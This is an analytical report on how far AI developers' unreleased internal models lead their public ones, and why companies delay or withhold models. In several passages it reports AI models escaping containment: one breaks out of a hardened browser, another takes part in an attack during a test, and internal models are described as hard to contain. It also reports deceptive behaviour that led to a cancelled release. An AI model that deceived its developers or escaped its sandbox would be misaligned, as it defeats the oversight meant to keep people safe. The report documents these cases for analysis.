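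Delaney and Acharya were more accurate when they warned in 2025 that some important systems might never become public. Anthropic later kept Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, from general release. The competition that Shlegeris describes did not force Anthropic to release it, although it may have encouraged the company to release Fable 5 two months after the announcement. Waits have probably become shorter for the models that reach the public, but several strong models have not reached it at all.

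It is harder to tell whether such cases are becoming more common. Anthropic began publishing company-wide risk reports only in February 2026, and a company that shelved a model in 2022 would have had no comparable place to report it. An increase in known unreleased models could therefore come from more disclosure, more withholding or both.

The two sides disagree less about what would happen next. Shlegeris expected the employees' advantage to shrink in the near term but thought the trend could reverse if one company pulled ahead, for example because its models were speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its models and could sell finished applications that reveal little about the model underneath. Delaney and Acharya thought the same incentive was already influencing companies. Even a well-documented fall in lags between 2023 and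 2026 would not show what a company with a secure lead would do.

The shorter wait may not have narrowed the capability gap, because progress had sped up. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 during GPT-4's six months of internal use at the older doubling time, and by about 1.9 during the 105 days to Fable 5 at the pace of November 2026. The comparison is only illustrative, since Fable 5 is not a delayed copy of Mythos Preview.

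### Models without an interval

An average of these lags would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly a product but has not been released. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report from September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Gizchina, which had expected the release in October, described it as both dropped and delayed in *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The difference affects the statistics, because a delayed model's lag is still growing, while a cancelled model will never have one.

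Other models don't appear in the table because they have no usable dates, including Anthropic's Model 2 and an unnamed model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model, according to Forlini. AI Frontiers gives the example of Gemini for Google, a coding assistant for Google's engineers that the company trained on its proprietary data for internal use only. Such a tool could be in use for years without ever having a release lag.

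Leaving out unreleased models makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. The bias is strongest for recent models, because those with short waits enter the record first. Suppose a developer finishes two models in January 2026, then releases one after two months and the other after fourteen. In December 2026, the record contains only the two-month wait. The true average is eight months, but nobody can calculate it until March 2027. An analyst comparing models from 2022 and 2026 would therefore see waits appear to shorten, even if developers were holding models just as long as before.

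Statisticians' standard way to handle this problem is to count each unfinished wait as "at least" its length so far, as they do for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. This would work for Mythos Preview, which on 9 June had gone at least 105 days without a general release of its own. It fails for Model 2, because an analyst needs to know when the wait began. The method also assumes that unreleased models will eventually come out at roughly the usual rate, which is wrong for a model that its developer never meant to sell.

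The dates are also a selected sample. Anthropic gave the date of 24 February while explaining an unusual review it held for an unusually strong model. Amodei mentioned when Sonnet was trained while comparing it with a Chinese competitor's model. The passages Pistillo quotes on more routine releases, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mention internal use but give no dates for it. The known intervals may therefore come disproportionately from models that were exceptional in some way, and there is no reason to expect that developers held routine models for equally long.

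Model names also make the lag before release harder to measure. If OpenAI corrected the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and released the result as GPT-6.2 Astra, it had held the underlying work for longer than the new name suggests, and the release would add a long lag to the record. The lag would be short if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra separately and never released the older model. Customers would have received the same product on the same day in either case.

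## How far ahead unreleased models are by the developers' own figures

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published capability figures for models that outsiders could not use, so analysts no longer have to infer the gap at these companies from release dates alone. On Anthropic's general index, an internal model was about 1.5 points ahead of the company's best released model in July, or three to four weeks of progress. By November the lead was 6.9 points, or two to three months of progress.

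### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers models that existed on 15 July, two of which were unreleased. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so it added little or nothing to the capability gap. Model 2 was stronger, and Anthropic measured the difference in two ways.

The first measure was CoBench, which tests how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers on 449 real research problems. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. If the score is the share of problems solved, Model 2 solved about 56 more problems than Mythos 5.

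Some of that difference could be chance. If a model passes or fails each problem, and the problems are independent, a score near 50 or 60% on 449 problems has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.3 points, probably somewhat less when both models attempt the same problems. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is nearly four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for its 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is weaker. Mythos Preview also beat its successor, Mythos 5, by 4.5 points, which could easily be chance.

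On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) used a chart METR published in November and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two internal models, including Model 2, and public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year.

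A difference of 1.5 points is also close to the limit of what such an index can detect. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and o3's range is about three points wide. Anthropic's index draws on more benchmarks, so its error may be smaller.

### Why Model 2's lead looks larger on CoBench

An index like the AECI treats each benchmark score as the result of a contest between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. In simplified form,

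expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Each model gets a single C for everything it can do. If a model improves greatly on one benchmark in a hundred and stays the same on the others, its C hardly changes.

Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a notes page titled *Epoch AI*. CoBench covers one kind of work. Anthropic used Model 2 for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, so it may well have trained the model mainly for such work. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills, and that the AECI therefore understates how useful the model is inside the company.

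Model 2's CoBench score could instead overstate how much better it is at research in general, if its training tasks resembled the problems in CoBench. CoBench is more relevant to how much Model 2 helps Anthropic's researchers, while the AECI is a better guide to what ordinary customers are missing.

The models' ranking can also change with the task. CoBench puts Mythos 5 below the older Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better at developing exploits.

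Anthropic judged the improvement smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz takes the choice of comparison as a sign that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. This inference is weak because the comparison sets only an upper limit on the improvement, which could have been much smaller.

Even a modest lead can matter if it brings a model near a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

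### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. He proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on their progress.

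OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761 and its internal model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and measures loss per token, the difference of 0.029 means the internal model gives the correct next token a probability about 3% higher on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, this compounds to a probability about four trillion times higher for the whole passage.

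Dividing the difference in loss by the rate of progress gives the internal model's lead in months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The internal model is a little over two months ahead at the newer rate, and would be about sixteen months ahead at the older one.

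The choice of rate therefore matters more than the precision of the two losses, and it is open to dispute. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes much of the sudden fall to a backlog. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, the fast rate will end once the backlog is gone, and a lead of 0.029 will take longer than two months to close.

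The curve may also contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this, and that OpenAI has admitted its sample of text is small. The token problem would distort comparisons with the oldest models more than the comparison between two models from November 2026.

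### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his company's figures on 4 December. His charts include three internal models, from August, September and November. The table compares them with the models Anthropic released between June and September, using the values that 机器之心 reported.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Status | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
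| Fable 5 | June | Released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Released | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan confirmed that the November model, which had the lowest loss of the internal models, was the strongest Anthropic was using internally. Its loss was 0.012 lower than that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The loss of released models fell by 0.013 from June to September, and at that rate the internal model's lead is nearly three months. The lead is more than four months if the rate is calculated from Mythos Preview, which had the same loss as Fable 5 but dates from April.

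The November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the AECI. That is just under three months of progress at 29 points a year, or a little over two months at the faster pace of the Fable models between June and September. Anthropic tested all its own models in their best internal configuration, so the 6.9 points are a fair estimate of the capability gap, but not of the access gap.

A rough comparison of each internal model with what customers could use at the time shows that the gap grew. In August the internal model was 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1. In September the next one was 2.4 points ahead of Fable 5.2, or 4.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 if Fable 5.2 was not yet out. In November the lead was 6.9 points. Anthropic's internal models improved by about 3.5 points a month during this period, while its best released model stayed the same after September. At that rate, two months without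 a stronger release would be enough to produce a gap of about seven points.

The chart shows only three models, and the company chose them. It gives no reason to think the gap will keep growing, since releasing the November model would immediately close most of it.

Model 2 is probably not the August model in the chart. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which scored 169.9. Adding Model 2's lead of 1.5 points gives about 171.4, more than four points below the August model's 175.8. They could still be the same model if Anthropic recalculated the index in the meantime or trained Model 2 further after 15 July.

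### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

The November models had losses of 0.225 at Anthropic and 0.732 at OpenAI. Kaplan pointed out that only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's model is three times better.

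Units alone can create a large difference in loss. A model with an average loss of 0.8 per token has a loss of 0.2 per character if the tokens are four characters long. The choice of text can also change the loss, because computer code, with its fixed grammar and repeated names, is easier to predict than a novel.

Expressed as a percentage of loss, the internal lead is about 5% at Anthropic and 4% at OpenAI. Using percentages would correct for a simple difference in units, but not for differences between the texts on which loss is measured. Every text contains some detail that no model could predict, such as an arbitrary number, so loss cannot fall below a certain floor. A 4% improvement is harder to achieve near that floor than far above it, and neither company's floor is known.

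Loss can be misleading even when comparing models from the same company. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and Kaplan noted that changing this schedule can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. An internal model may therefore be further ahead than its loss suggests.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Loss also omits everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considered this a serious drawback of using loss to limit progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

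OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost identical losses of about 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902, but their AECI scores rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, at 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI had focused on building a larger base model for GPT-4.5 and on training o3 to reason.

Anthropic's August model is a more recent example. Its loss was lower than that of Opus 5.5, which customers received in September, so it was ahead by that measure, but it was 1.6 points behind on the AECI. Its loss was almost the same as Fable 5.2's, yet Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher on the AECI. The August model may have had less reinforcement learning or less effective training tasks.

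A lead in loss is therefore best understood as a sign of how strong a model could become once the developer has finished training it. For Anthropic's November model, the AECI score confirms that much of this advantage had already become usable ability. No AECI score is available for OpenAI's internal model, and Anthropic did not have one either.

How much capability OpenAI's lead represents is especially uncertain because progress on its loss has sped up more than progress on the ECI, a measure of capability. According to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before.

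### The Axios report of 24 November

Two days after Pachocki's post, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than those they had released. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the models were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely. Mills added that the internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

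Mills gave no test scores. In their replies, the companies discussed safety and did not dispute the description of the models. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The four months between the two accounts may explain why the description seems hard to reconcile with Model 2's lead of 1.5 points. Between mid-July and November, the score of Anthropic's best known internal model rose from roughly 171 to 186.3, an increase about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o1. People describing Anthropic's internal models in late November probably meant a model much stronger than Model 2.

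Whether a lead of 6.9 points counts as "far more powerful" is partly subjective. The lead is about one and a half times the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and slightly larger than the difference between o1 and o3. If it represents two to three months of progress, the internal model's time horizon would be about 1.5 to 1.8 times that of Fable 5.2, at the doubling time of November 2026. Customers would notice an improvement of this size, but some single public releases have brought improvements at least as large.

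The sources may also have had particular tasks in mind. They emphasised mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and Model 2 was well ahead on research problems but scored barely higher on a general index. Their impression could also come partly from greater computing power rather than better models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that the companies have roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, though he gave no calculation.

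There is also reason to discount the sources' accounts a little, because employees worried enough to talk to a reporter are not a random sample of staff. Several of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit before safety. Their alarm about control could be justified even if they overestimated the capability gap, because a model can be hard to contain without being far ahead of the released ones.

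For Anthropic, the accounts are compatible because the gap was small in July and had become substantial by November. For OpenAI, the published loss supports the claim that a stronger model existed, but it doesn't show whether that model was far more capable or only somewhat more so.

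## Why developers delay a model or never release it

A gap like Anthropic's in November may last for weeks or become permanent, depending on why the company is holding back its stronger model. Developers have given several reasons, and outsiders suspect a few more.

### Misuse

A developer chooses its staff and partners but cannot vet every customer, so after general release it has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters to stop malicious users. Delaying release gives the developer time to improve the filters and potential victims time to prepare.

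In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size. The fears look exaggerated in hindsight, but if they had proved right, OpenAI could not have taken the weights back.

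The danger was much better documented when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, engineers with no security training could ask the model for an attack in the evening and have a working one the next morning. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement.

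Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Quartz (2026), a small group of unauthorised users still gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, through what Anthropic described as a contractor's systems.

The value of such a delay depends on how soon rivals catch up. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later, most likely because it settled for filters that were strong but imprecise. According to Axios' *Anthropic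 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the launch "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that the filters would send some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model.

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August for a similar reason. Its safety framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Further tests confirmed that it had. In one, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

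OpenAI spent part of the delay training Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with such requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra still helped in about one case in twelve, which is one reason OpenAI also used filters and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

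### Unfinished safety work

A model can also do harm without a malicious user. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to show that its training environments could contain its models before it could resume full training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many of Astra's workloads stayed paused after the two-week break in training, until engineers had moved them into more isolated environments. This work delayed the release even though it had nothing to do with customers.

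Testing can also uncover a fault that takes longer to fix than the test took. OpenAI reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour. In August the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in the same article that developers need enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than a delay of fixed length.

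Developers do not always decide alone whether the public can use a model, because governments can delay or suspend access. A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the US government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web dates the shutdown to 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in August, so the interruption was temporary.

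### The cost of running a large model

A larger model usually needs more computing power for each token it produces. Chips that are serving customers cannot train new models or run experiments at the same time. A company short of chips may therefore prefer to keep a model that takes a lot of computing power to run for its own staff.

Developers may delay a model because it is too expensive to serve. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. The draft described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said that Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Demand for Claude was already outgrowing the company's server capacity, and its services had become less reliable.

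When Anthropic restricted the model two weeks later and cited security, sceptics suspected the real reason was that it could not handle the extra demand. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported both the suspicion and Anthropic's reply that its motive was purely safety. OpenAI had an interest in spreading the suspicion. According to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, OpenAI sent investors a note that cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of computing had influenced the decision, and presented its own larger supply as an advantage. Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence than either company's public statements, and it makes Anthropic's claim that safety was its only motive hard to believe.

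Safety measures add to the cost. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

As models get better at research, developers could find it harder to choose between selling computing power to customers and using it for research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, eleven of whom worked or had worked at frontier developers, in August and September 2025. One interviewee estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this would gain more by using the computing power for research than by selling it to customers for $200,000.

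### Rivals, distillation and smaller models

In twelve of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers made the same point as Delaney and Acharya, that selling a research-capable model helps competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power as a reason to keep such models internal, and in six they brought up security and the spread of capabilities, including through distillation.

Keeping a model internal denies rivals the answers they would need to distil it, that is, to train their own model on its output. A rival can distil a released model without stealing its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions through ordinary accounts. The rival then gets part of the result of the original developer's research for the price of the questions.

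There is better evidence that distillation leads developers to restrict what customers can do with a model than that it leads them to withhold the model entirely. Fable 5's filters, for example, send some distillation-related requests to the older Opus 4.8. If such a filter works, it costs the developer less than giving up sales of the model.

Developers can also sell a distilled model and keep the original in-house. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to do this to save money and to keep their large models away from rivals. The developer then pays to run the large model only while it generates training data for the distilled one, not every time a customer uses the product.

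Meta planned to use Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights, partly as a teacher for smaller models. When Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, it was still training the model but had already used it to help train the much smaller Llama 4 Maverick, which it released the same day.

### Disappointing models and experiments

Meta also intended to release Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal results, and that the leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta does not appear to have released the model since.

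Behemoth shows that an unreleased model is not necessarily a powerful one. Its failure became public only because Meta had announced the model early and employees talked to reporters. Companies have little reason to publicise a model that turned out badly, so there are probably many more failures than outsiders know about.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was an exploratory version rather than a failed product. A company has to train a model to find out whether new data or a new training method works, and most exploratory models have served their purpose once the company has the answer.

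This explains why Anthropic trained Model 2 without planning to sell it, but not fully why the company kept the model internal after finding it better than its best product and using it heavily. One possible reason is that any launch takes a lot of work. Anthropic would have had to test the model for release, adapt its filters and write a system card, for a lead of about a month on the company's general index. Fable 5.1 came out in August and scored higher, so Model 2 would have been out of date within weeks.

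### The pressure to release

An unreleased model earns nothing directly, and its advantage over rivals' products shrinks every month. Ten of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release models. One of them, a startup founder, thought other researchers overestimated how likely companies were to keep models secret, because companies need to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's annualised sales had reached $19 billion by the end of February 2026, largely because of its coding tools. The company raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so it now has shareholders who expect that growth to continue.

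Competition also weakens promises to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training models that became too powerful for it to control. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Customers also press developers to release models sooner. Astra's staggered launch frustrated users so much that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

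Recruitment can be a reason to release a model or to hold it back. Researchers like to work on models that people have heard of, and people interviewed by Field and colleagues expected a culture of boasting to make capabilities public. But a reputation for caution also attracts candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. At OpenAI, several leading safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without the pause.

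Developers also learn from their users, who try things that testers would not think of. A company that keeps a model internal has far fewer people to find its faults. Before releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to launch its new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model, so that it could correct them in ordinary use while the risks were lower.

These pressures seem strong enough to get most models released eventually, but they may not be enough for a model whose main use is AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about such models, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews took place before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

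### Judging a stated reason

A company may have several reasons for holding back a model and give the one that sounds best. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said it delayed models in 2026 to keep an advantage over competitors, although researchers mentioned this reason most often. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can compare what a company does next with the table, which shows what to expect if each reason were the main one.

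| Main reason | Limited access | Price | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Vetted users who can help with defence | A price cut does not end the restriction | The same model with filters on dangerous uses |
| Unfinished tests | Mainly testers | Little effect | The same model later, or a corrected one |
| Shortage of computing | Whoever pays most, or a fixed number of customers | High at first | Wider access once the model is cheaper to run |
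| Fear of distillation | A few trusted customers, with limits on bulk use | Little effect | A smaller model, with the original kept internal |
| Disappointing results | Little or none | Low, if the company sells it at all | A different model |
| Marketing | Famous partners and much publicity | High, if exclusivity is part of the appeal | General release soon, with few real changes |

Mythos Preview fits two of these rows. After their free credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. But Anthropic also chose organisations that maintain important software, allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity and promised them up to $100 million in free use. A company that only wanted to ration its computing power could have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose.

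The later releases point more clearly to misuse as a reason for restricting models. Fable 5 went on general sale in June at $10 and $50, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. That was 40% of Mythos Preview's price, so cost was no longer an obstacle to selling a model of this strength. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version with fewer filters later cost only $8 and $40, yet the company still limited it to vetted users. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but if cost had been the only problem, the restriction should have ended when the price fell. Instead, Anthropic kept it for the dangerous abilities and lifted it for almost everything else, as we would expect if the aim was to prevent misuse. A shortage of computing power probably contributed to the decision in April, but it cannot explain the later restrictions.

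A footnote in the system card complicates the misuse explanation. Anthropic wrote there that its formal safety policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company used its own judgement, and had published no test that outsiders could use to determine when the restriction should end. OpenAI's case is easier to check because its framework defined the Critical threshold before Astra existed.

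The table is less helpful for Model 2, which had no limited access and no price. Anthropic would have behaved the same way if it had kept the model to speed up its own research. But it soon released a stronger model, Fable 5.1, which counts against that explanation, because a company determined to protect its lead would have kept that model private too.

### The charge of marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with people who see Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering for marketing, and noted that the company released a version of Mythos only two months after declaring it too dangerous for the public. The Next Web pointed out the close timing of three events in June: Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on the 1st, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development on the 5th and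 released Fable 5 on the 9th.

The main reply is that others could check the danger. The makers of OpenBSD and other affected software had fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many of the rest, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that let it prove later that it had known about a flaw without revealing the flaw now. Its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. Willison, an independent programmer who did not get access, thought the risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

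Anthropic also did not fully control the publicity, because the leak in March forced it to confirm the model's existence and announce it earlier than planned. Anthropic released Fable 5 after two months, but this is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because the filters sent the most dangerous requests to another model. The release would be stronger evidence if the filters were easy to get around, as the Center for AI Safety suggested they might be.

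A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it, so the benefit is only weak evidence against the warning. The marketing explanation fits best when a company announces a model with great publicity. It fits Model 2 poorly, because Anthropic disclosed that model in a 186-page risk report and never offered it to anyone.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. This had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted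 the passages on both decisions but merged them with a separate decision in the essay, to delay pretraining the next model by at least six weeks.

The pause on release has no fixed end, and it widens the capability gap for as long as Anthropic keeps improving its internal models. It may partly explain why the company's best public model stayed the same from September to November while its internal models advanced. Delaying internal use narrows the access gap, because staff have to wait as well. Delaying pretraining slows progress on the internal models themselves.

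*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could suggest that the pause was marketing, or investors may just have expected the delay to cost little. Anthropic also committed staff to the work. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The next release will give better evidence of its motive. If Anthropic paused because of misuse, the new model should have measurably better filters, and the company should be willing to wait even if a rival launches first.

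Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the companies should stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The companies could still sell products built with the models, for example in science or for businesses, without giving customers the models. Others wanted the companies to go further and stop training new models.

Keeping models internal would remove most malicious users and make distillation much harder. It would also leave outsiders with less information, which one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called a big risk factor. And it would do little to prevent the harm a model can cause by itself. OpenAI separates these dangers in its plan for Astra, noting that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during a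 test.

Anthropic relied on the same objection when it replied to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of its models.

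## Results announced before the model that produced them

A company can publish a model's results while keeping the model internal. Since July 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each announced a competition score or a theorem before customers could use the model behind it. Outsiders learned from each announcement that a stronger model existed, and saw one example of what it could do.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

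The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 contestants won. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the model kept to the contestants' time limit and had no access to the internet or other tools. OpenAI had not entered the contest, and gave the model the problems after seeing it do well on related tasks.

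Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students'. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) notes that the coordinators confirmed the answers but did not examine the system behind them. Willison pointed out that both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

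Altman wrote that GPT-5 would come out soon, but that OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for "many months". A reader who quoted the statement on Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Google's Thang Luong, by contrast, told Axios that the company's model was "very close to the main Gemini model" already available. Google planned to give the model to trusted testers first and then to subscribers.

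Subscribers received a weaker version on 1 August. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* described it as a faster variation that reached bronze level on the same problems in internal tests. The gold-medal version, which could take hours on a problem, went to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

### How long the public waited for a gold medal

The olympiad problems do not change, so researchers can measure how long the public waited for a model that could do as well on them. The wait began on 19 July 2025, but its end date depends on what counts as doing as well.

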